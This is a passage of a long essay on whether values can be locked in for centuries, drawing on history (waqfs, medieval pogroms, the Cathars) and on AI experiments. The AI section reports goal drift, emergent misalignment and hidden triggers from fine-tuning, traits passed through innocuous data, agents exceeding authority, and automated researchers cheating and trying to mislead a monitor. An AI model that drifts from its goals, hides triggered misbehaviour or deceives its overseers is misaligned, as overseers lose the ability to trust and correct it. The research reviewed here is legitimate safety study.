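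Even so, judges allowed administrators to exchange ruined buildings for other property, and to grant leases so long that the tenants ended up with most of the value. Both practices kept endowments going but also let dishonest administrators enrich themselves. A soup kitchen that Sultan Suleiman's wife founded in Jerusalem in 1552 still feeds people. Other endowments ended when governments wanted the property or the control, as when Egypt abolished family endowments in 1952. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that the rigidity of the waqf made it hard to move wealth to new uses and contributed to the Middle East falling behind economically. If he is right, the founders' wishes were partly carried out, and later generations were poorer as a result.

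### Attitudes that nobody planned to preserve

People also pass on attitudes without a text or trust fund. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while other towns left them alone. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, asked whether the towns that had killed Jews remained more antisemitic than the others six centuries later. Their main sample has 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods.

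| | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi share of the vote in 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Attack on the synagogue in 1938 | 94% of towns | 79% of towns |

Towns with a medieval pogrom were still about six percentage points more likely to have an attack in the 1920s after allowing for a town's size and its shares of Jews and Protestants. But there were only 20 attacks, 19 in the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and one in the other 88. If one more of those 88 towns had had an attack, the ratio of the two rates would have fallen from about seven to under four. And 92% of the towns with a medieval pogrom had no recorded attack in the 1920s, so even if we take the figures at face value, a medieval pogrom only made a later attack more likely.

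Voigtländer and Voth think antisemitism lasted because few people moved in or out of these small towns and local customs kept it alive. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. The link was weaker in trading cities and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. The link also doesn't seem to reflect what rulers wanted. The councils of Basel and Strasbourg meant to protect their Jews in the plague years, but a crowd in Basel forced the council to give way, and a mob in Strasbourg deposed it.

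Family upbringing alone could hardly preserve an attitude for that long. Voth cites research by Dohmen and colleagues in which parents' attitudes explain between 7% and 11% of the variation in their adult children's trust and willingness to take risks, a correlation of at most about 0.33. If each generation's attitudes were shaped only by the previous generation's, the correlation would be about 0.04 after three generations and practically zero after the roughly 24 between the two waves of violence. Voth notes that long-run transmission can be stronger than this calculation implies, for instance when circumstances revive a dormant belief. Community traditions like Deggendorf's festival could also renew an attitude that families were losing.

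Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans from ethnic groups that lost more people to the slave trade trust others less today. Neighbours and even relatives sometimes sold people to the traders, so parents had reason to teach their children suspicion. This also holds for people who have moved elsewhere, which suggests that they carry the distrust with them and are not just reacting to poor surroundings.

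Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn studied the plough, which requires more upper-body strength than a hoe and so may have given men more power in the household. Fewer women work outside the home today in societies whose ancestors farmed with ploughs. To test whether the plough was the cause, they compared places where the soil could support crops suited to ploughing with places where it supported other crops. Voth thinks the case would be stronger if they had also shown that these societies treated women less equally in the past.

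A regime's own attempts to shape values may have a weaker effect. Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that Germans who grew up under Communism favoured more redistribution than West Germans did, but that the gap was closing and would disappear within one or two generations. Later work by Sascha Becker and colleagues found that the East differed from the West before 1945 in church attendance, women's employment and support for the Communists. Some of the difference attributed to four decades of dictatorship may therefore predate it.

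### Are these findings real?

In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), the economist Kelly objected that neighbouring places tend to be alike for many reasons. If southern towns had more pogroms in 1349 and, for some unrelated reason, more Nazi voters in 1928, a hundred of them would look like a hundred separate pieces of evidence for a link but would amount to something closer to one. A year later, Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

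Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value from two unrelated random patterns, in which nearby towns had similar values. A standard test wrongly found a link between the two 38% of the time, when it should do so only about 5% of the time.

They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Their full correction removes broad geographical patterns and treats the map as a few large regions, usually four, instead of hundreds of independent places. The table gives the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the reported one if no link existed. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

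| Result | Original test | With a simple geographical trend | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Plough use and women's role | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Slave trade and mistrust | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |

Only two of the 30 results kept a p-value below 0.05. Conley and Kelly emphasise that this doesn't prove the effects are absent. With so few independent regions, a real effect can be impossible to distinguish from chance.

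The pogrom study holds up best of the three. Voigtländer and Voth partly answer the criticism by also comparing each town with its nearest neighbours that had a different medieval history, typically about 20 miles away. In that comparison, the difference in attacks during the 1920s was about eight points, which a broad north-south contrast could not easily produce. Voth argues more generally that studies are most credible when they measure the same trait in both periods. The pogrom study does this, but the plough and slave-trade studies don't. He accepts that many findings in the field are doubtful, but concludes that persistence is real. The two sides also agree about the statistical danger. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, warn that an extreme form of geographical dependence can produce false results, and provide software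 to test for it.

Timothy Guinnane and Philip Hoffman have made a separate criticism, that the pogrom results depend on including Bavaria. *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* reports that without Bavaria the effect on attacks in the 1920s falls from 6.1 to 4.6 points and is no longer statistically significant. It correctly points out that a gap this small between two uncertain estimates may be due to chance. But it claims that the estimates "barely change", although the effect on the 1928 Nazi vote halves, from 1.4 to 0.7 points. Some German towns probably did remain more hostile to Jews for centuries, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

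### Destroying rival values

A ruler who can't rely on tradition might try to eliminate the alternatives. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. The Cathars are his clearest case of successful suppression. They were Christian dissenters in southern France who, according to their opponents, believed an evil power had made the material world. Innocent III's crusade against them began in 1209, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

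War did only part of the work. When the crusaders massacred the people of Béziers in 1209, the local bishop had a list of only a little over 200 heretics, so most of the dead must have been Catholics. Cathar preachers were still active when the crusade ended in 1229. From the 1230s, papal inquisitors questioned whole villages, kept written records and compared what people said years apart, while the French crown tightened its hold on the region. The Cathars also had a fatal weakness. Only their "perfects", a small group who lived under strict vows, could perform the rite that made new perfects, so the movement could not renew itself once the inquisitors had caught them all. The last one known in the region died at the stake in 1321. (Some historians doubt that the Cathars ever had an organised church, in which case the inquisitors destroyed less than they believed.)

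The Church failed against opponents who had somewhere to hide or someone to defend them. The Waldensians, another twelfth-century movement it condemned, survived in Alpine valleys and still exist. The Hussites of Bohemia had an army and defeated five crusades between 1420 and 1431. German princes protected Martin Luther, and printers produced his books faster than anyone could burn them. Suppression worked in Languedoc because a strong government helped the Church there for generations, but the Church never had such help everywhere at once.

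Some governments that controlled a whole country still failed to eradicate a religion. The Tokugawa shogunate banned Christianity in 1614 and killed or expelled the priests. In 1865 a group of villagers told a French priest in Nagasaki that they shared his faith, which their families had practised in secret for more than two centuries. Their prayers had become a mixture of Latin, Portuguese and Japanese that they only partly understood. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, but they held power for less than four years, and Buddhism is the state religion again.

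If persecutors have an 80% chance of wiping out a creed in each of ten independent refuges, they have only an 11% chance of wiping it out in all ten. There would be no foreign refuges from a dominant institution, and its AI systems could do the inquisitors' work everywhere without tiring. This history therefore gives some support to the case for lock-in, because AI might remove the usual limits on suppression. But getting rid of rivals doesn't keep the winner's values fixed. The Church defeated the Cathars and later changed its own teaching on usury and slavery.

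### Rigidity or reinterpretation?

The traditions that lasted for millennia generally combined fixed words with flexible meanings. One likely reason is that each new group of rulers had to choose to adopt them. Suppose a tradition survives only if ten dynasties in turn accept it. If its rules are so specific that each dynasty has only a 50% chance of accepting them, the tradition has a 0.1% chance of lasting through all ten. If it can adapt enough to raise each dynasty's chance to 95%, it has a 60% chance. Many flexible movements have also vanished, but it is hard to find a detailed moral programme that lasted for a thousand years without flexibility.

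People can also reinterpret dormant memories. Voth describes research on Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. For most of the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union, and it gained more support in those towns than elsewhere. Street names and coats of arms had preserved the memory of the attacks, but politicians decided how to use it.

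Older traditions were flexible mainly because each new dynasty had to be persuaded to keep them. An AI-enforced constitution would not face that pressure, because there would be no new dynasties. New circumstances would still require interpretation, as commerce did for the rule on usury, but a stored copy of the founder's mind might interpret the constitution more faithfully than judges or theologians have interpreted older rules. No historical institution has had such an interpreter, so the drift of every earlier founder's values does not show that these values would drift too.

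History is more informative about the harm lock-in could do. In all the legal cases here, a court, a parliament or a government that wanted the property could eventually override the founder. MacAskill's scheme is meant to take that power away from everyone. If Stephen Girard had been able to use it, the school he founded would still admit only white boys.

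## Experiments: how stable are the values of present AI systems?

An AI-enforced constitution would need AI systems that keep the values their makers give them while they work, learn and help to build their successors. Researchers can already test parts of this on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it is processing, which includes its instructions and a record of its work. A change in either could make its values drift.

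### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested drift caused by context. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, and no share served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails from investors and news about successful rivals pushed the model towards the other goal, though nobody ordered it to change. The drift score was the fall in the proportion of available money that the model put into shares serving its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

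When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest on the profit goal. Adding a few sentences of instruction to ignore everything else almost eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the models were told to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought across 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares. Seeing no drift in 240 runs is still compatible with a true drift rate of about 1.2% per run. A system with that rate would have only a 29% chance of completing another hundred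 runs without drifting.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so the length of the record doesn't explain the drift. The more of the models' own replies they replaced with nonsense, the more the models drifted. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

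Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then let the weaker GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and gave its records to a newer model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued in the wrong direction. Some other models recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully.

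When Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A ruler might not want this kind of stability, because his AI officials could keep following the old constitution after he amended it.

The weights stayed the same in all these tests, so clearing the context would have restored the original model. That supports the nightly reset that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. But a fresh copy that takes over a ten-year investigation has to read the file, and the handover experiment suggests it could pick up its predecessor's drift from it.

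A model that keeps its goals in one setting may not keep them in another. GPT-5 mini was among the most reliable fund managers, but in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) it drifted more than the other models towards safety-related values. The programming agents in that experiment had to follow rules that conflicted with privacy or security, and they broke the rules more often when something in their surroundings appealed to those values. Similarly, Arike and colleagues had found that an email about helping pension funds swayed their models more than a blunt demand did. A ruler's models would therefore probably drift more if his orders conflicted with what they learned in training. Outside such tests, agents have sometimes exceeded their authority, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

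### Do models have consistent preferences?

The goals in these tests came from written instructions, but the values in MacAskill's scheme would come from training. It isn't obvious that training gives a language model anything as definite as values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can describe its choices. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

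The rankings contained preferences that no developer is likely to have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also had more similar rankings, even across model families, perhaps because they had trained on much of the same text. If so, a panel of AI judges with different designs may share more flaws than its founders expect.

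Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. A ruler could welcome this tendency in a system that already had the right values, but it would make a mistake in the system's values harder to correct.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that each model has a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Suppose a model has one ranking and makes random errors. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly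 every case, the models broke this rule more than chance could explain, and controlling for the wording and order of the questions didn't remove the violations. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their explanation is that each model has several consistent rankings and that one of them, chosen at random, determines each answer. For the car dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The evidence against one ranking seems stronger than the evidence for several. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit had only one ranking, so something else must explain the inconsistency there. Several rankings also seemed necessary to explain how some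 models compared city populations, which have right answers and don't involve values. And all seven models were fairly small, while Mazeika and colleagues found the most consistency in the largest models.

If a model has several rankings, letting many copies vote may not produce a stable ruling. Suppose a third of the copies rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the copies then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The result depends on the order in which the institution holds the votes, and adding more copies doesn't help.

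A ruler would care more about what AI systems do than about what they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of seven newer models in four subject areas, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. But the paper also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder, with no reliable effect. It also cites research in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent and often differed from the values they reported.

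### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of examples, changes a model's weights. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

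The same training didn't have this effect when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers. They also found the effect in a model that had not had safety training, so safety training can't be the only cause.

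This could be a serious problem for a dominant institution, because it would have to train its AI systems for unpleasant jobs. If it taught AI investigators to deceive smugglers, they might start deceiving their superiors too. Explaining the purpose of the deception in the training examples might prevent this, judging by the experiment in which users asked for insecure code.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where the score on a deception test worsened by 23 percentage points, but found it in few of the models it tested from four open families. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an objection by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data poorly imitates full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. It also cites an experiment in which training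 on harmless examples, such as outdated names for birds, unexpectedly changed the identity a model adopted.

Mixing in ordinary examples seems to reduce misalignment, but it may also hide it. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in standard tests whatever the proportion of insecure code in its training. It gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding, and gave more of them if its training had included more insecure code. This trigger was easy to produce, unlike the one that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry about, but testers who didn't think of it would have approved the model.

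Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. An institution that let old AI systems write training data for new ones therefore couldn't rely on reading the data to check which values the old ones were passing on.

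### Can AI repair AI?

An institution that detected a change in its systems' values might be able to reverse it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten known faults to fix in smaller models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and compared scores on several tests. The human researchers kept back a further test, on which the top method for each fault scored better than the untrained model. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

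Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas for the study, with up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The best automated method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after about six hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

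A smaller experiment is more relevant to lock-in because it tested whether one AI system could align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, close to the 72% that the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the early version had already had some alignment training, so the result provides little evidence about whether a system could align a much more capable successor.

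A monitoring system caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight the AI tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. The monitor relied partly on the AIs' written reasoning, in which they sometimes openly stated their plan to cheat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor could therefore miss much more cheating by a system that was trying hard, especially if its written reasoning no longer revealed its plans.

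Value drift may also be much harder to repair than these ten faults, because each of them already had several tests, but an institution would have no test for whether its AI still understood a founder's idea of justice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on questions like this could go wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. The work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so everyone would be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not. Automated repair seems a good remedy for faults that people can define and measure, but it doesn't fix a flaw shared by all the people and AI systems that check the work.

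### Lock-in without a ruler

Values or beliefs might also become fixed unintentionally because many people rely on the same kind of AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people and one AI adviser trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making new, imperfect observations and consults the AI, which learns from everyone's current opinions. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice, the AI learns from their updated opinions, and the cycle repeats.

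In the model, whether the group goes wrong depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, their trust in the AI, and the AI's trust in them. A trust of 1 means treating someone else's opinion as being as reliable as one's own. Everybody eventually finds the truth if the product is 1 or less, and nobody does if it is more than 1. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. At 0.11 the product is 1.21, so old opinions gain 21% in weight each time they go round the loop between the people and the AI. After 20 rounds they count about 45 times as much as at first, and new observations, which add only a fixed amount each round, can no longer correct them.

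Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to simulate 100 people discussing political and social questions with an adviser that had read all their opinions. On one question, opinions that had started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. Since the same model played everyone, real people would probably agree less quickly. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the theory, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different uses, and in some cases variety increased.

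The mathematical result concerns a factual question, where new observations can show that a belief is wrong, so it applies to values only by analogy. The result also leaves out outside influences such as fact-checking, and people may trust an adviser less as the group it draws on gets larger.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model values more directly. In their simulation, 1,000 people each have a personal AI assistant. At any time, some set of values works best in the surrounding society, and this set keeps changing. People adjust through experience, copy their neighbours and occasionally experiment. The assistant, however, learns its user's values from the past and pulls the user back towards them. (The paper calls the strength of this pull "alignment strength", but it is really a measure of influence.)

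For one user in a steadily changing society, the equations show that the assistant multiplies the distance by which the user's values lag behind by 1 + *α*/*λ*, where *α* is the assistant's influence and *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. The equations also give the time a user takes to adjust to a single sudden change. The table uses the paper's standard settings, including a *λ* of 0.1, and ignores neighbours and experimentation.

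| Assistant's influence (*α*) | Lag compared with having no assistant | Steps for the remaining gap to halve after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | about 14 |
| 0.1 | 2 times | about 32 |
| 0.5 | 6 times | about 89 |

A user may not notice the lag, because the assistant still agrees with them. In a simulation of an extreme shock, people whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted for the rest of the 150-step run and kept using the assistants throughout. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but it looks more like a long delay than lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, because in the single-user equations the gap eventually closes as long as people keep learning from experience. The model also assumes that an assistant only pulls people towards their past, though it might introduce them to new ideas.

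The two models have opposite implications for whether AI should learn more from its users. In Tomašev's model, an assistant that updates faster does less harm because its picture of the user is less out of date. In Qiu's, an adviser that gives more weight to users' opinions makes a permanent error more likely because it treats its own advice, repeated back by users, as evidence. Neither model requires a single ruler, but a ruler who relied on a flattering assistant could get caught in the same feedback loop as anyone else, and his values might then become fixed without his intending it.

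### Copying values and choosing them

All the tests on AI systems lasted hours or weeks, but a founder would need to know whether values stay fixed for centuries. A system has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if its yearly risk of drift is about 0.07%. To be 95% confident that the risk is below that, testers would need about 4,300 years of operation without a failure, which they could get by running 4,300 copies for one year. But this would measure only the risk in a system's first year, so it would miss any drift that takes decades of learning to appear. It would also be much weaker evidence if the copies shared a flaw.

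Exact copying is the part of MacAskill's scheme that already works for a model's weights, but it also preserves values that nobody chose. If someone restored GPT-4o from a backup in five hundred years, its answers would presumably still imply that one Japanese life is worth about ten American ones.

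## Models and forecasts: what survival over millennia requires

Nobody can test whether an AI-enforced constitution would drift over a thousand years, so estimates of how long one would last have to come from simple models and the judgement of people who have thought about the question. The models can't supply the true risks, but they show which assumptions matter most.

### Lock-in escape velocity

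In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. They can also lock in more over time, for example by securing only their own power at first and fixing particular laws later.

Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so *n* stages take 10 × (2^*n* − 1) years. Seven stages last more than 1,000 years, and seventeen last more than a million. The table compares a government that has a 10% risk of failure at every stage with one whose risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage.

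| Stages completed | Years passed | Survival with a 10% risk at every stage | Survival if the risk halves at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 150 | 66% | 82% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |

The assumption of a steady 10% risk per stage requires the yearly risk to fall from about 1% in the first decade to about one in six million in the seventeenth stage, which lasts about 655,000 years.

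If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of survival levels off near 81%, because the risks never add up to more than 20%. A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if all its future risks add up to a finite total. Even a falling yearly risk can add up without limit, as it does when each stage is twice as long as the last and carries the same 10% risk. The yearly risk then halves at each stage. If it fell to a quarter instead, the total would stay finite.

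Over a few thousand years, this distinction matters less than it seems. A government with a 10% risk at every stage is certain to fall eventually, but it would still have about a 1% chance of being in power after 88 trillion years. A small annual risk that never falls reduces the chance of survival much more. Suppose the government whose risk halves at each stage also faces a 0.01% chance every year that somebody finds a fatal flaw in its software. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years drops from 81% to about 30%, and its chance of surviving 100,000 years is practically zero. To reach escape velocity, the rulers must therefore keep reducing every serious risk, including those they haven't thought of.

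*AGI and Lock-in* gives some reasons why a regime might be able to become safer in stages. It wouldn't have to commit all the resources for stability at the start, and its engineers could learn from experience how to build more stable AI. The founders wouldn't even have to know which values they wanted to fix. They could make society stable in other ways and then reflect for hundreds of years, gradually becoming less likely to change their minds.

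That last possibility is a problem for the claim that the founders' values would last. A ruler who spends four centuries deciding what to make permanent may choose something he would have rejected at the beginning. In that case, the regime would have reached escape velocity without preserving the values he started with.

MacAskill also thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists, since a group needs only enough security to reach the next stage. He thinks somebody could probably start such a process today. The historical record gives this view little support, because empires did not become more secure with age and premodern states became less secure as they aged.

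### When nobody knows the hazard rate

These calculations treat the risks as known, but people are unsure whether an AI-run regime would be fragile or extremely stable. Suppose somebody gives 80% weight to a yearly hazard of 1%, which would be low for a modern autocracy, and 20% weight to a hazard of 0.001%. The weighted average is about 0.8% a year, but using it in the survival formula produces a badly wrong result over long periods.

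| Period | Survival if the rate is 1% | Survival if the rate is 0.001% | Correct estimate, weighted 80 to 20 | Estimate from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 99.9% | 49% | 45% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 99% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 years | practically zero | 90% | 18% | practically zero |
| 100,000 years | practically zero | 37% | 7% | practically zero |

Nearly all of the estimated probability of surviving 1,000 years comes from the stable case. Halving the annual hazard in the fragile case, from 1% to 0.5%, would raise the 1,000-year estimate by only half a percentage point. Reducing the weight on the stable case from 20% to 5% would cut that estimate to about 5%. Research on whether values could last for millennia should therefore focus on whether a very stable regime is possible at all, and much less on how quickly a fragile one would fail.

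The mixture also means that the longer a regime survives, the more likely it is to be the stable kind. That chance rises from 20% at the start to 41% after a century and 97% after 500 years. The regime's apparent yearly risk falls from 0.8% to less than 0.03% over those 500 years, through the same survivorship effect that can make old constitutions look safer. In MacAskill's account, by contrast, the rulers actually reduce the risk. An outside observer who knew only that a regime had lasted 500 years couldn't tell which explanation was right.

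When *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution as "50% likely to be very stable", it means there is a 50% chance that a much better informed observer would expect the institution to last for a very long time. It doesn't mean that the observer would give it even odds of lasting that long. An institution that is 50% likely to be very stable in this sense might have a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost the same chance of lasting ten thousand.

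### States that nobody leaves

Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a system can enter it but never leave. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering such a state will eventually enter one.

Karnofsky points out that lock-in might take much less calendar time. Societies of digital people could run much faster than human ones, so a great deal of history could happen before the end of this century. A society running fifty times faster, with a 0.1% chance of lock-in for each year its members experienced, would have a 63% chance of lock-in within 20 calendar years.

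The argument assumes that absorbing states exist. Suppose instead that a society in a seemingly permanent state has a 0.01% chance of leaving it each year. If the society enters such states at a rate of 0.1% a year, it will spend about 91% of its time in them, but each spell will last 10,000 years on average, and the next spell may lock in completely different values. If the chance of leaving is 0.34% a year, as it was for empires, the society will be locked in less than a quarter of the time, and the average spell will last about 300 years.

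It also assumes that the chance of entering lock-in does not fall towards zero. A society might get better at preventing lock-in, just as a ruler might get better at staying in power, and the same arithmetic applies. If the chance of lock-in is 10% this century and halves in every later century, society has an 81% chance of never being locked in.

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument doesn't show which outcome would become permanent. Suppose that each year there is a 0.01% chance that a single ruler takes permanent control and a 0.09% chance that many powers make a permanent agreement. One of these will almost certainly happen eventually, but there is only a 10% chance that it will be the single ruler.

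### When later events cancel early influence

Early influence may also disappear before society reaches any permanent state. The philosopher Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* to test longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions could affect the far future.

In his model, somebody acts today to make it slightly more likely that the world will be in some better state a thousand years from now. After that, nullifying events happen at a constant average rate *r*. These events either end the better state or bring it about, and once one has happened, the world's starting state no longer matters. The chance that no such event has happened after *t* years is *e* to the power −*rt*, almost the same as the formula for a constant hazard.

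Suppose a ruler fixes in place values that would otherwise have lost. Two kinds of event could end his effect on the future. One is a successful revolt against his regime. The other would happen in the world where he lost, if some later movement imposed the same values anyway. Models of how long a regime lasts leave out the second kind, so they overstate how much its founder changes the future.

Tarsney considers a donor who can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes deliberately cautious assumptions about the second option. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value only if *r* is below about 0.0135% a year. At that rate, the original difference has an 87% chance of lasting a thousand years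 and a 26% chance of lasting ten thousand. If humanity never leaves the solar system, *r* has to be below about one in 80 million a year.

Uncertainty about *r* changes the result for the same reason it changed the survival estimates. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1-in-1,000 chance that space settlement happens, or less than a 1-in-1,000 chance that, if it does, nullifying events are as rare as one in a million years. Those two small chances together are enough to make the extinction work worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes, because so much could be at stake in a large, stable future. He is uneasy that the conclusion depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. The result also isn't evidence that such stability is likely, since a one-in-a-million possibility can dominate an expected-value calculation and still almost certainly not happen.

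Tarsney expects nullifying events to be more common for changes to values and institutions than for extinction, because people can more easily undo those changes or make them later. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary political reform will matter in ten thousand years. It applies less clearly to MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, whose purpose is to stop people from undoing it. Tarsney allows that some features of values and institutions might lock in strongly, but he suggests we may understand societies too poorly to know which ones.

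His model is compatible with the absorbing-state argument, and the two can be combined. Suppose that each year until lock-in, there is a 1% chance of an event that cancels today's influence and a 0.1% chance of lock-in. The chance that today's influence survives until lock-in is then 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9%. If lock-in is as likely as cancellation each year, the chance is 50%. So even if society will eventually settle into a permanent state, today's leaders will have little influence over which one unless it happens soon. The case for worrying about whoever controls the first AGI depends on lock-in following AGI quickly.

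### What past failures prove

Every regime that hoped to last for millennia has failed or is still young. How much this should lower the estimated chance that an AI-run regime would last that long depends on whether those regimes are similar enough to it to base a prediction on.

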